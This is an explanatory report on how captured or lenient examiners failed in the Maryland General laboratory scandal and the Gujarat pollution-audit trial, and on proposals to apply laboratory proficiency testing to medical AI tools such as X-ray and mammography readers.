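An examiner may go easy on a site because the site pays it, because the two belong to the same profession, or because the site could choose someone else next time. Maryland General Hospital in Baltimore kept its accreditation while its laboratory released unreliable HIV and hepatitis C results for 14 months. In Gujarat, a state in western India, economists changed who chose and paid the examiners of polluting factories and measured how the examiners and the factories responded.

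### A laboratory accredited with distinction

Between June 2002 and August 2003, Maryland General tested blood for HIV and hepatitis C on faulty equipment, and the laboratory's own control samples showed the fault. *Maryland lab case little to learn, lots to remember* (Paxton, 2005) describes how someone edited the control results until they looked acceptable, and how the laboratory ignored confirmatory tests that contradicted its own results. Staff complained repeatedly, but testing continued. A senior official of CAP, which accredited the laboratory, thought the hospital had cut staff too far and had apparently let an administrator take control from the laboratory's director. The hospital's president told CBS News that executives knew nothing until the state informed them in January 2004.

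The hospital said about 460 patients were affected. The Advocate's *Maryland hospital's suspect lab had received highest rating* (2004) reports more than 2,200 possibly inaccurate results. Retesting confirmed the overwhelming majority of them, according to Representative Elijah Cummings (Congressional Record, 2004), but for months nobody could have told a patient which results to trust.

Inspectors had visited during this period. Maryland's health department investigated a complaint from July 2002, which the state's health secretary later called too vague to lead inspectors to the fault. In October 2002 the state cited the laboratory's director over quality assurance. Westgard reports that a 13-member CAP team then found nine deficiencies in April 2003, including the director's failure to monitor quality control. The team did not notice that the controls were failing, and CAP still accredited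 the laboratory "with distinction".

A technician finally exposed the fault by going to the state after the hospital dismissed her in December 2003. At a 2006 House hearing on GAO's review of laboratory oversight, Cummings said that the testing machine had sprayed the technician with infected blood and that she had contracted both viruses. The state sent inspectors in January, but the hospital waited until March to tell the public, saying it had not wanted to alarm people who might not be affected. The health secretary thought this was too long, according to Capital News Service's *state officials say hospital took too long to warn of faulty* (2004). CAP learned of the matter only from the newspapers. It then reinspected the laboratory and withdrew accreditation from two areas of testing.

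The hospital hired a full-time quality specialist, sent monthly reports to the state and stopped taking on new laboratory clients (The Washington Times, 2004). By August 2004 federal officials considered the laboratory back in compliance, according to *Blowing the Whistle on the Tip of the Iceberg* (Westgard, 2005).

A pathologist from another hospital told Paxton that the rules were never designed to detect fraud. That is a fair defence of the inspectors, because edited records look like good ones. An AI scheme could make such editing harder. If the rural clinic ran a few known X-rays through its tool every week, the tool could send the answers directly to the scheme's organiser before anyone at the clinic could change them.

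### What the government's auditors found

Cummings and two colleagues asked GAO whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. GAO interviewed federal officials, ten state agencies and the main accreditors, as well as nine of the 36 people who had inspected Maryland General for CAP since 1999. It concluded that the data were too poor to show how many laboratories had serious problems, and that the oversight system tended to hide such problems.

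Most laboratories knew when inspectors were coming. State agencies gave up to two weeks' notice, CAP gave about seven weeks, and COLA, which mainly inspects doctors' offices, gave about twelve. Officials in two states had seen quality control records all in the same handwriting and ink colour, as if someone had filled them in at one sitting. A CAP inspector described a pathologist who had signed off about three months of records the night before a visit. COLA replied that laboratories could not fabricate much of the evidence at short notice, and that its inspectors were trained to spot last-minute repairs. GAO accepted that inspectors who arrived unannounced might find a doctor's office closed, but saw no reason for twelve weeks' warning.

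Complaints were rare, partly because staff feared for their jobs and partly because they did not know where to complain. In October 2004 CAP began to require a poster with a telephone number in every laboratory it accredited. Complaints rose to 22 a month, from about 11 earlier that year. The posters may not explain the whole increase, because complaints had already risen from 7 a month in 2003 to about 11 in 2004, the year of the Baltimore scandal, before any posters went up. At least some of the extra complaints were valid, since CAP substantiated 70 in 2004, up from 40 in 2003.

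Laboratories also had little reason to fear punishment. From 1998 to 2004, CMS proposed sanctions against more than 9,000 laboratories and imposed them on 501. CMS explained that most laboratories corrected the fault within the period allowed, which was the purpose of proposing sanctions. That does not explain why only 30 of the 274 laboratories with the same serious deficiency at consecutive inspections received sanctions. CMS objected that two failures in the same category could have different causes. Three other laboratories received no sanctions even though COLA had concluded that they cheated by sending their PT samples elsewhere, for which they should have lost their certificates under the rules at that time.

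CAP's inspectors were mostly volunteers from other CAP laboratories. Each laboratory had to inspect a similar one at least once every two years. The inspection team's leader was typically a pathologist who directed another laboratory in the area, and the members were often the leader's employees. Until April 2006, CAP's rules allowed competitors to inspect each other and team members to ask for business at the end of a visit. Inspectors told GAO that a leader could have a deficiency downgraded to a recommendation, which would not appear in the report. GAO called this an appearance of conflict of interest but did not show that it had led volunteers to let bad laboratories pass.

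The most revealing numbers in the review come from federal checks on state inspectors between 1999 and 2003. Some federal officials went along with the state's inspector, and others inspected the same laboratory separately within 60 days:

| How federal officials checked | Checks | Found a serious deficiency the state had missed |
|---|---|---|
| Together with the state inspector | 826 | 1 (0.1%) |
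| Separately | 274 | 13 (4.7%) |

Part of the difference may be innocent. An inspector probably takes more care with a federal official in the room, and the two can add a fault the inspector overlooked to the report before it is counted as missed. Joint visits are therefore a poor measure of what the inspector does alone, and they made up three-quarters of the checks.

### What changed afterwards

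CAP and the Joint Commission began unannounced inspections of most of their hospital laboratories in 2006. CAP also tightened its rules on conflicts of interest and made training compulsory for its inspectors. CMS limited notice of inspections to two weeks for everyone else, hired more staff for the programme, and told state agencies to stop giving laboratories repeated chances to correct the same fault.

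GAO eventually recorded ten of its 13 recommendations as implemented. CMS declined to make almost all checks on accreditors independent, or to hold PT four times a year instead of three, and it chose a brochure over compulsory complaint posters. GAO closed as implemented its recommendation that CMS review accreditors' rule changes before they take effect, although the latest data GAO describes, from 2008, showed that CMS was still late. No published figures show whether a case like Maryland General's became less likely.

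### Auditors whom the polluters paid

Unlike GAO, which could only describe the existing system, researchers in Gujarat could compare two systems operating side by side. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial of its environmental audits, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

A court had introduced these audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire a certified private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. On paper, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of any firm that filed false reports.

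But the plant chose the auditor and paid the bill. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 to carry out. At that price, an auditor could hardly stay in business without skipping some measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues left about half of them under the usual arrangement and changed four things for the others:

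- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse.
- A central pool paid the auditor, so the plant paid nothing directly.
- The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for an honest audit and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.

In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

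### False reports and pollution

The clearest sign of false reporting was a pile-up of readings just under the legal limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, this is the share of readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit:

| Arrangement | According to the auditor | According to the repeat check |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central pool and checks | 39% | 14% |

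Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. The changed arrangement reduced this to about 5 points.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they too reported more violations at plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Choosing examiners of good character may not be enough to prevent capture.

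Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the changed arrangement than in the comparison group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty comparison plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11. They put the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but call both figures tentative.

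The share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Nearly all of the improvement from honest reporting came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator was more likely to act against them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For plants less than 50% over the limit, the share was under 10%.

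The trial tested the four changes and the bonus as a package, so its results don't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who did the checks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

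### How an examiner becomes lenient

Examiners have a reason to be lenient when the organisations they examine can choose them, even if no one asks for leniency. GAO did not examine whether American laboratories choose lenient inspectors. Assigning examiners at random removes the incentive to be lenient. An AI scheme with a single national organiser, like Norway's Noklus, would not need random assignment, because clinics would have no other organiser to choose. If several organisers competed, a public body could assign clinics to them, perhaps for three years at a time so that each organiser could get to know a clinic's equipment.

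Assigning examiners doesn't remove the problem of dependence on fees, because a site could still pay its examiner for a good report. Paying examiners a fixed fee from a central pool makes this harder, and repeat checks make it risky. If an examiner falsifies five reports and a random 20% of reports are checked, the chance that at least one false report is checked is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The fee also has to cover the work. If a company offered to assess a clinic's AI tool for less than it costs to have specialists read the test X-rays, it would most likely be skipping some of the work, as happened in Gujarat.

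This evidence applies most directly to tests that an AI developer commissions for its own product, because the developer, like a polluting plant, profits from a good report, even a false one. A clinic that privately tests how well its tool works has less reason to want a flattering result. If an insurer or regulator began to use the score, that would change, and the clinic would need an examiner it had not chosen.

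An examiner that does not depend on fees can still be lenient. State inspectors work under contract to CMS and do not depend on any one laboratory's business, yet six states reported no serious deficiencies in 2004, while South Carolina reported them in about a quarter of its laboratories. GAO heard that some inspectors preferred teaching to citing faults. Noklus shows that teaching can be valuable, but an adviser may be reluctant to fail a clinic after months of helping it. A scheme could have its advisers help clinics and leave the scoring to other people or a computer.

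Shared professional membership is harder to remove, because a pathologist who inspects a neighbour this year may expect an inspector from the same circle next year. The same worry underlies the dispute over the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include large hospitals and technology companies. Organisers can at least choose examiners from another region, keep employees off teams that their own manager leads, and withhold the names until the visit.

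Whoever sets the pass mark can make all the other safeguards useless. American accreditors write their own standards, which CMS must find at least as strict as the federal ones. CMS completed several of these reviews an average of about 40 months late. The Joint Commission introduced new standards in January 2004. When CMS examined them closely a year later, it found them weaker than the law required in several critical areas. CMS itself told inspectors not to formally cite breaches of some new quality control rules for two years, then extended this by about two more, partly because laboratories had not accepted the rules.

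In an AI scheme, the main route to capture would probably be making the test too easy. A computer can compare a tool's answers with the correct ones, which leaves less room for invented results than there was in Gujarat. But whoever chooses the X-rays can leave out small lung collapses, and whoever sets the pass mark can put it just below the most popular product's score. A body that neither sells AI nor organises the tests should set the pass mark before each round. It could also pay outside radiologists to re-read a random share of the test cases and judge whether they were too easy.

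### Examiners who know the work

CAP replied to GAO that people who work in laboratories make good inspectors. It said that the review contained no evidence that its volunteers did worse than full-time inspectors, and that its laboratories mostly did better on PT than others. The PT comparison is weak evidence, because CAP accredits many large hospital laboratories that might do well under any inspector. But GAO's evidence against the volunteers was also indirect. They inspected about one laboratory a year, while full-time inspectors inspected 30 to 200, and two-thirds of recent volunteers had had no formal training in the previous three to five years.

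Excluding all insiders would be a mistake, because someone who has never run an analyser may not recognise a suspicious control record, and someone who has never read a chest X-ray cannot say whether a faint line is a collapsed lung. The engineers in Gujarat had expertise without a conflict of interest. They knew how to take the measurements because their colleges audited the most polluting class of plants, but they could never become auditors of the plants in the trial.

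Much of the expertise in AI belongs to developers and to large hospitals that build or sell their own tools. A scheme could still use specialists from those hospitals to establish the right answers, as long as they read the X-rays without seeing any tool's output or knowing which products the organiser would test. They would have much less opportunity to favour their employer's product than if they also set the pass mark or decided which clinics had failed. Investigating faults in a clinic's installation requires a different expert, who understands the software and can see how the clinic uses it. The developer's engineers may know most about that, so once the organiser had recorded the score, it could ask them to explain a failure.

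## Proposals to apply laboratory rules to medical AI

Several groups have proposed that American hospitals check AI tools under rules like those for laboratories. Many of the people behind these proposals work in laboratory medicine, where a test that did well in the trials that led to its approval can do badly in ordinary laboratories.

In his 2024 lecture *So You Think You Know What "Diagnosis" Means?*, the pathologist Brian Jackson gives an example from breast cancer. Hormone-based treatment helps only women whose tumours carry certain receptors, and tests for these receptors performed well in trials that the FDA oversaw. Ordinary laboratories then preserved the tissue in different ways and used different cutoffs for a positive result. Some of their tests gave false negatives, so in the early 2000s many women missed a treatment that would have helped them. Jackson considers PT critical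 for catching such faults.

The lecture describes a similar failure in AI. Epic, which sells software for patient records, built a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Jackson criticises the model's accuracy goal and the lack of local validation, ongoing calibration and proficiency testing (PT) to compare hospitals.

### What each proposal asks for

In *Regulation of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Jackson, Sendak and colleagues (2025) make the broadest proposal. They compare the quality management needs of laboratories and medical AI, find that most of CLIA's principles apply to both, and suggest how to modify the CLIA model for AI. Central review of products would continue, but each institution and its professionals would also be accountable for the quality of their AI for as long as they used it.

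Herman, Reece and Weissman (2024) made a similar proposal in *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine*, about a week after Jackson's group published theirs. According to Penn LDI, their university's health economics institute, they want hospitals to have an accountable person, like a laboratory director, who would verify that each tool works there and keep records. Riskier tools would get closer review. Companies that host AI would take on some duties, as commercial laboratories do. Local oversight could also cover tools that academic hospitals build for their own use, which most of those hospitals believe are exempt from FDA review.

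The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), a professional society, makes the most direct request for EQA. In a 2025 letter to the FDA, ADLM proposed that sites analyse blinded samples, whose correct values they do not know, and send their answers to a third party for scoring. The sites would still know they were being tested. ADLM thought these tests would be particularly useful for tools that adapt over time or would cost too much to check regularly against patient outcomes. In July 2026, ADLM's *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* repeated the request and asked professional societies, regulators and accreditors to develop the scheme together. Hospitals would also have to validate each tool on their own patients before using it.

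The College of American Pathologists (CAP, 2026) suggested to the federal health department that its accreditation and proficiency testing (PT) programmes could serve as a model for AI. CAP-accredited laboratories must take part in PT or check their accuracy another way at least twice a year, and CAP wants AI to be monitored at least that often.

| Proposal | What it covers | Who checks | How often | Who pays |
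|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | How an institution manages its AI | The institution, under rules adapted from CLIA | For as long as the tool is in use | Deployers, if CLIA's fees carried over |
| Herman and colleagues | Each tool in the place that uses it | An accountable person on site, with outside review | Continuously, and more closely where the risk is greater | Unresolved |
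| ADLM | Answers to samples with values unknown to the site | A third party | "Ongoing", with no set interval | No payer named for EQA |
| CAP | The continued accuracy of AI systems | Independent accreditors and PT organisers, such as CAP | At least twice a year | Federal money to develop tests and data; laboratories already buy their own PT |

Payment is the least developed part of these proposals. Herman and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled it, and they expect resistance from companies that sell record systems. ADLM wants insurers' payments for AI to cover the cost of overseeing it, because otherwise hospitals may gain more from installing a tool quickly than from checking it. CAP wants the government to pay for AI separately from doctors' fees. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, must offset any increase in spending on those fees with cuts elsewhere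 in the fee schedule.

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells PT, accredits more than 8,300 laboratories, and would be an obvious candidate to run a scheme for AI. But its members also have to follow the rules, and its *CLIA's future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026) called CLIA an adequate baseline and urged regulators not to expand it. Jackson is a medical director at ARUP Laboratories, and Herman runs a hospital laboratory. They know how laboratory oversight works in practice, but people in their position may overestimate how well it would suit other departments.

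### Where the law stands

Innolitics, a consultancy for device companies, says in its commentary *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026) that CLIA applies to facilities that examine material from the human body. CLIA therefore does not cover the rural clinic's X-ray tool. Congress could extend the law to such tools. CMS could instead require local checks under its existing rules, which Penn LDI lists as a competing proposal.

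CMS has not decided how to treat software that analyses laboratory results. In early July 2026 it proposed a payment rule under which companies without a CLIA certificate could perform certain analyses. ADLM asked CMS to withdraw the proposal and first decide how to regulate such companies. In their July request for comments on the 1992 rules, CMS and the CDC also asked whether facilities that only process data should come under CLIA, and how laboratories verify image quality, AI tools, computers and monitors. Comments closed on 14 September. The request does not itself change any requirement (Lippiello and Maitland, 2026, *The Future of Lab Compliance*).

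### Can small deployers test alone?

The argument for a shared scheme depends on three premises: small deployers cannot test AI on their own, a common set of cases would reveal their failures, and deployers would correct any failure they learned of.

The low rates of testing at independent hospitals support the first premise. Even a hospital with experts may lack the information it needs to test an AI system. CAP says that laboratories cannot adequately validate or monitor a system if its developer withholds essential details as proprietary. A federal rule requires developers of some predictive tools to disclose such details, but the health department has proposed repealing that requirement. CAP opposes the repeal.

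Small sites can still do some of the work. If it takes two minutes to run an X-ray through the tool and record the answer, 25 X-rays would take a nurse 50 minutes. Choosing the X-rays, establishing the right answers and interpreting the result take much more expertise, and a shared scheme could do all three for the clinic.

One objection to the proposals is also based on clinics' lack of resources. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes an article by Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan. Price argues that local oversight takes expertise, infrastructure and staff that many small or underfunded hospitals lack. The work then falls to doctors and nurses, who are short of time and often miss flaws in a model, even with tools meant to help them. They also tend to trust a computer's recommendation over contradictory information,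 known as automation bias.

In *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI*, Panch, Duralde and colleagues (2022) wanted local health systems to regulate most medical AI, with central regulation only for tools that work without a clinician's review, could do great harm or serve a whole country. They considered this impossible at the time because it would first need a new medical specialty, clear rules on liability, open data, records of which patients AI had affected, and public involvement. They also acknowledged that their approach would move the burden of regulation to clinicians and hospitals without reducing it.

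Herman and colleagues' proposal partly addresses this problem because, like CLIA, it would require less of sites that use only low-risk tools. Companies that host AI would also do some of the work. ADLM adds that hospitals could build on the quality systems their laboratories already have. This is a reasonable answer for a small hospital with a laboratory and a director, but it does little for the rural clinic, which may do only waived tests and have no director, and whose X-ray tool is too risky for an exemption.

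EQA addresses Price's concern better than local oversight alone, because the experts would work for the organiser rather than for each clinic. A clinic would still need someone to act on a bad result, but several clinics could share that person, as about 65 Norwegian sites share each Noklus adviser.

Price's long-term solution is to test whether an AI product can work safely with little supervision, and then have experts check random samples of its output. A small clinic would then have less to do. But testing in a single place can miss flaws. In one of Price's examples, a model for finding pneumonia on X-rays worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings. A central test with X-rays from many hospitals would probably have exposed that flaw, but it would not have shown whether a particular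 clinic had installed the model correctly.

### How much forty clinics can learn together

If a tool gives the wrong answer in 2% of cases, a clinic that tests it on 25 cases has about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵) of seeing no errors. The clinic could then easily conclude that the tool is perfect.

If 40 clinics each test 25 different cases, the organiser has 1,000 answers and can expect 20 errors. About 95% of the time it will see between 12 and 29 errors, which puts the error rate between 1% and 3%. The errors may also show a pattern that no clinic could have noticed alone, such as several missed collapses at the very top of the lung.

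The gain mostly disappears if the organiser sends all 40 clinics the same 25 cases and they all use the same hosted model (one that runs on the vendor's servers). The expected number of errors is still 20, but the model will normally give every clinic the same answers, so errors come in blocks of 40. The organiser will see no errors about 60% of the time, 40 errors 31% of the time, and 80 or more 9% of the time. It would learn little more about the model than a single clinic could. If the organiser treated the 1,000 answers as independent, it would usually report with great confidence that the model never erred or that the model's error rate was at least twice its true value.

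Clinics with different products fall somewhere in between, because some cases are hard for every product, and developers may have trained their products on similar data. If ρ is the correlation between two clinics' errors on the same case, then m clinics that all test the same k cases learn about as much as they would from this number of independent cases:

mk / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 40 clinics, 25 shared cases and a 2% error rate, this gives:

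| Correlation (ρ) | If one clinic's tool gets a case wrong, chance that another's does too | Equivalent number of independent cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 204 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 49 |
| 1 (same model) | 100% | 25 |

Even a modest correlation wastes most of the effort. To measure a tool's error rate, the organiser should therefore give clinics different cases. If the clinics all use one hosted model, the organiser could run 1,000 cases through it directly, without involving them. This would be ordinary product testing and would be cheaper than EQA.

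Shared cases are better for comparing sites. If clinics receive different X-rays, one that misses three collapsed lungs may have had harder images than one that misses none. An organiser could combine the two designs by sending each of 40 clinics ten shared cases and 15 that no other clinic receives. This would provide 610 distinct cases for measuring the model and ten for comparing all the clinics directly.

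### What a site assessment finds when everyone uses the same model

When clinics use the same model, some installation faults are easier to detect. The organiser can run each case through a correctly installed copy to get the expected answer, even if that answer is medically wrong. Any clinic that gets a different answer probably has a fault in its own installation. Twenty-five cases will usually be enough to reveal such a fault, though they are too few to measure a 2% error rate. If a fault changes 10% of the tool's answers, the chance that at least one of the 25 will differ is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

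This method is well suited to detecting wrong settings. If the rural clinic's alarm threshold is too high, X-rays showing obvious lung collapses or obviously healthy lungs will still get the right result, so they won't reveal the error. The organiser should therefore include X-rays that the model scores just above and just below the proper threshold, because their results are the first to change when the threshold is wrong.

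Comparing answers can reveal old versions in the same way. Some clinics may run a copy on their own computers that nobody has updated, or a vendor may move its customers to a new version at different times. The tool could report its version with each answer, but comparing answers would also reveal a failed update that left the old model with the new version number. CAP warns that changes in one system can affect others connected to it, so a clinic's tool may behave differently even if nobody has changed it.

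Faulty data feeds are harder to detect, because the test data has to pass through them. For example, a tool that predicts which patients will deteriorate may expect blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre. A normal value of 108 in those units is 6.0 in millimoles per litre. If the clinic's computer sends 6.0 without converting it, the tool will treat a healthy patient as having dangerously low blood glucose. A nurse who types the organiser's case directly into the tool would miss this error. To find it, the clinic would have to enter a test patient into its record system and let the data reach the tool by the usual route.

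Some differences between sites arise even earlier. In a February 2026 letter, ADLM explained that two laboratory instruments can give different numbers for the same substance, each correct by its own method, and that this can cause errors in tools that rely on fixed thresholds. In its objection to the payment rule, ADLM notes that the colour and appearance of tissue in digital slides also change with the scanner, the stain and the way staff prepared the tissue. A finished image or typed result from the organiser bypasses all of these steps. To test them, the organiser would have to send physical material, such as tissue for the laboratory to stain and scan, or review the clinic's own past cases.

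A clinic's error rate may also be higher than its test score suggests because its patients are unusual. Suppose the X-ray tool errs on 10% of patients with scarred lungs and 1% of everyone else. Its error rate will be about 1.2% in a test where 2% of the X-rays show scarring, but 3.7% at a clinic near an old mine where 30% of patients have scarred lungs. The clinic's answers will still match the organiser's exactly, because the tool is installed correctly. A large central test could report the error rate for scarred lungs separately, and the clinic could then work out its own rate if it knew what share of its patients had them. For rare combinations of traits, only a review of the clinic's own patients would help.

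The tool's answers will not show whether staff misuse it, so the organiser could also ask staff for their final decisions. If clinics share a model, the organiser will already know some cases that it gets wrong and could include a few of them in the test. If most clinics overruled the tool on these cases and one never did, an adviser could visit that clinic to see how its staff worked. Staff would know that they were being tested and might be more sceptical than usual, so the result would probably understate automation bias.

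### Would a clinic repair what the test found?

Laboratories can often repair the faults that PT reveals, as CAP's directors did in half of the investigations they reported. A clinic can likewise correct a threshold or a data feed, or update an old version, but it cannot retrain a vendor's model. If the model itself is weak, the clinic can only complain, use the tool more cautiously or stop using it.

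A poor score may not reveal the cause either. Panch and colleagues point out that it is not always known why an AI tool fails, since its inner workings are often obscure. The comparison with a correctly installed copy would at least show whether the vendor or the clinic should look for the fault.

Vendors have more reason to act when forty customers complain together, and they would have still more if they were liable for the harm. CAP wants developers to share liability with doctors. It also wants the government to repeal a rule that CAP says makes doctors answerable for discrimination by AI tools, because vendors know more about how they built the tools. Vendors do know more, but unless they took on the duty instead, repeal would remove one of a clinic's reasons to check whether its tool fails some groups of patients more often.

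Repairs can introduce new faults, so somebody has to retest the tool after each one. If a vendor updates its model every month, CAP's minimum of two tests a year would leave ten of the twelve versions untested. One person interviewed by Owens and colleagues imagined something like a car's service manual, with a check of the data and the model every three months, but that would still leave eight versions untested. For a hosted model, the organiser could run its test cases centrally after every update and involve the clinics only a few times a year.

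Performance can also change between updates. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a 2026 review, lists changes in laboratory data, analytical systems, patients and workflow among the causes. It recommends testing a tool silently before use, by having it process current patients' data without anyone acting on its answers. This can reveal errors, false alerts and extra work. A clinic could do the same after a major repair, if someone had time to compare the tool's answers with what happened to the patients.

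Nobody has yet shown that feedback from EQA makes deployers repair their AI. The laboratory evidence makes it plausible that they would repair faults in the installation, but getting faults in the model repaired would depend on pressure from customers or a regulator.

### Text with no single right answer

The laboratory model fits least well where AI writes text. Hospitals mostly use generative AI to draft consultation notes, and Penn LDI mentions false and missing information as a known problem with such tools. Two good doctors would write different notes about the same patient, so an organiser cannot set one correct note as the assigned value and measure how far each clinic's note differs from it.

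Experts running an external quality assessment scheme could agree on what any acceptable AI-written note must contain. For example, the test might be a recording in which a patient with a painful knee mentions that she is allergic to penicillin and stopped her blood thinner last week. The experts could list the allergy, the stopped blood thinner and the knee pain as required facts. They would then mark each fact as present, missing or wrong, regardless of wording, and count any statements that the recording does not support.

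An organiser could adapt two of CLIA's rules. It could apply the rule against grading disputed samples to each fact separately, so that a dispute over one detail would not leave the whole case ungraded. It could also require a perfect score on the facts where errors are most dangerous, as CLIA does for blood grouping. A tool that left out an allergy would then fail, however well it recorded everything else.

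Language models can also give a different answer each time. If a tool leaves out the allergy in 10% of its drafts, a single draft has a 10% chance of revealing this, and ten drafts of the same consultation have a 65% chance. Forty clinics that send the same recording to the same hosted model therefore waste slightly less effort than they would with X-rays, because each receives a new draft. Together they would learn how reliably the model handles that recording, but not how it handles others. The variation also makes installation faults harder to spot, because a draft that differs from the organiser's may be equally good.

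Marking would take about 167 hours of doctors' time per round if 40 clinics each submitted 25 notes and two doctors each spent five minutes on every note. Another language model could mark the notes much faster, but it might miss the same errors as the tool that wrote them, particularly if both came from one developer, so the organiser would need doctors to re-mark a random share.

The scheme should also measure agreement between markers carefully. If two markers each pass 95% of notes at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them on average (0.95² + 0.05²) without reading any. A better check is how often they both identify the same serious error.

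Advice is harder to mark than a summary because experts may reasonably disagree about it. If a tool suggests how to treat the painful knee, some may prefer rest, others physiotherapy or a scan. The organiser could accept any of these and fail only suggestions that the whole panel considers unsafe, such as a drug that the patient's allergy rules out. This would catch dangerous advice, but a clinic could not use the result to judge whether the advice it usually gets is good.

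## Medical AI systems on shared test cases

ADLM and CAP want proficiency tests for medical AI, and researchers in Britain have already tested AI with one designed for people. Everyone who reads mammograms (breast X-rays) for the UK's screening programme must take part in PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), an EQA scheme. Twice a year, the organisers load 60 difficult cases into each screening centre's own image system. The readers decide which women they would recall for more tests and mark the suspicious spots.

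PERFORMS confirms its cancer cases by biopsy and its healthy cases by a normal follow-up three years later, which is a firmer basis for right answers than a consensus of participants. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, cite recent work which found that PERFORMS scores accurately reflect how people read mammograms in real life. That would be better support than American proficiency testing has, but the finding is about human readers, and an AI tool may fail on different cases than they do.

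### A test for human readers, given to AI

Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested a commercial AI tool made by Lunit on two PERFORMS sets, 120 cases in all. RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that published the study, compares the tool with 552 human readers, or 68% of those in the national programme. The readers averaged 90% sensitivity (the share of cancers they recalled) and 76% specificity (the share of cancer-free breasts they cleared). The AI tool scored 91% and 77%.

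The researchers chose the AI's recall thresholds to match the human averages, so the match is less impressive than it looks. The tool scores each suspicious spot from 0 to 100. Its developer recommended recalling women at a score of about 10, but the matching thresholds were about 3. Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography* reports that the tool's sensitivity was 84% at a fixed threshold. The test also included only 70 cancerous breasts, so a measured sensitivity of 91% is compatible with a true value from about 82% to 96%.

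A later study was five times as large and used the developer's threshold. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, ran Lunit's tool on ten PERFORMS sets, with 600 cases, and compared it with 1,258 readers who had taken the same tests between 2012 and 2023:

| | Average human reader | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
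| Cancerous breasts recalled | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Individual cancers located and recalled | 83.2% | 87.5% |
| Cancer-free breasts cleared | 79.2% | 87.4% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. Lunit paid for the study but, according to Taib and colleagues, had no part in producing it, and the tool had no access to the cases during its development.

The table includes the second row because a tool can recall the right woman for the wrong reason. For five breasts, the AI's overall answer was correct, but it failed to locate four of the eight cancers they contained. A doctor who trusted its markings might have taken a biopsy from the wrong place. A scheme for AI should therefore check where the tool marks a problem whenever staff will act on the location.

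Researchers have since tried the approach elsewhere. Phillips, Satchithananda and colleagues describe a PERFORMS set of 75 three-dimensional mammogram cases, which was given to an AI model and to 88 readers from seven NHS hospitals. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* reports on a similar national test for readers in Australia, taken by 35 people and an AI system that the researchers had built.

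All of these studies tested products by running one copy of the AI, so a screening centre could not have used the results to check its own installation. But PERFORMS already delivers its cases to every centre, and a centre could also run them through its own AI tool. That would reveal a wrong threshold or an old version, though not a problem with the centre's scanner.

Mammography also shows that a software update can change a tool's behaviour substantially, so tools need retesting after each one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that one product's old version gave a high risk score to 87.1% of 737 screen-detected cancers, while the new version did so for 93.5%. These figures do not show whether the new version also gave high scores to more healthy women.

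### What a test rich in cancers leaves out

In Taib and colleagues' test, 27% of the breasts had cancer. The AI flagged 282 breasts with cancer and 111 healthy ones, so 72% of its flags were right. Cancer is far rarer in ordinary screening. If 8 of 1,000 women had cancer and the tool kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag about 132 women, only seven of whom would have cancer. It should raise fewer false alarms than that in real screening, because ordinary mammograms are easier than those in PERFORMS, but the test cannot show how many fewer.

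Test sets with many cancers may also distort the comparison between AI and human readers. Readers know that the set contains many cancers and may recall more women than they would at work, which makes their specificity look worse. Taib and colleagues call this a "laboratory effect" and think it unlikely to affect AI. Neither the readers nor the tool saw the women's earlier mammograms, which help readers notice changes in normal work.

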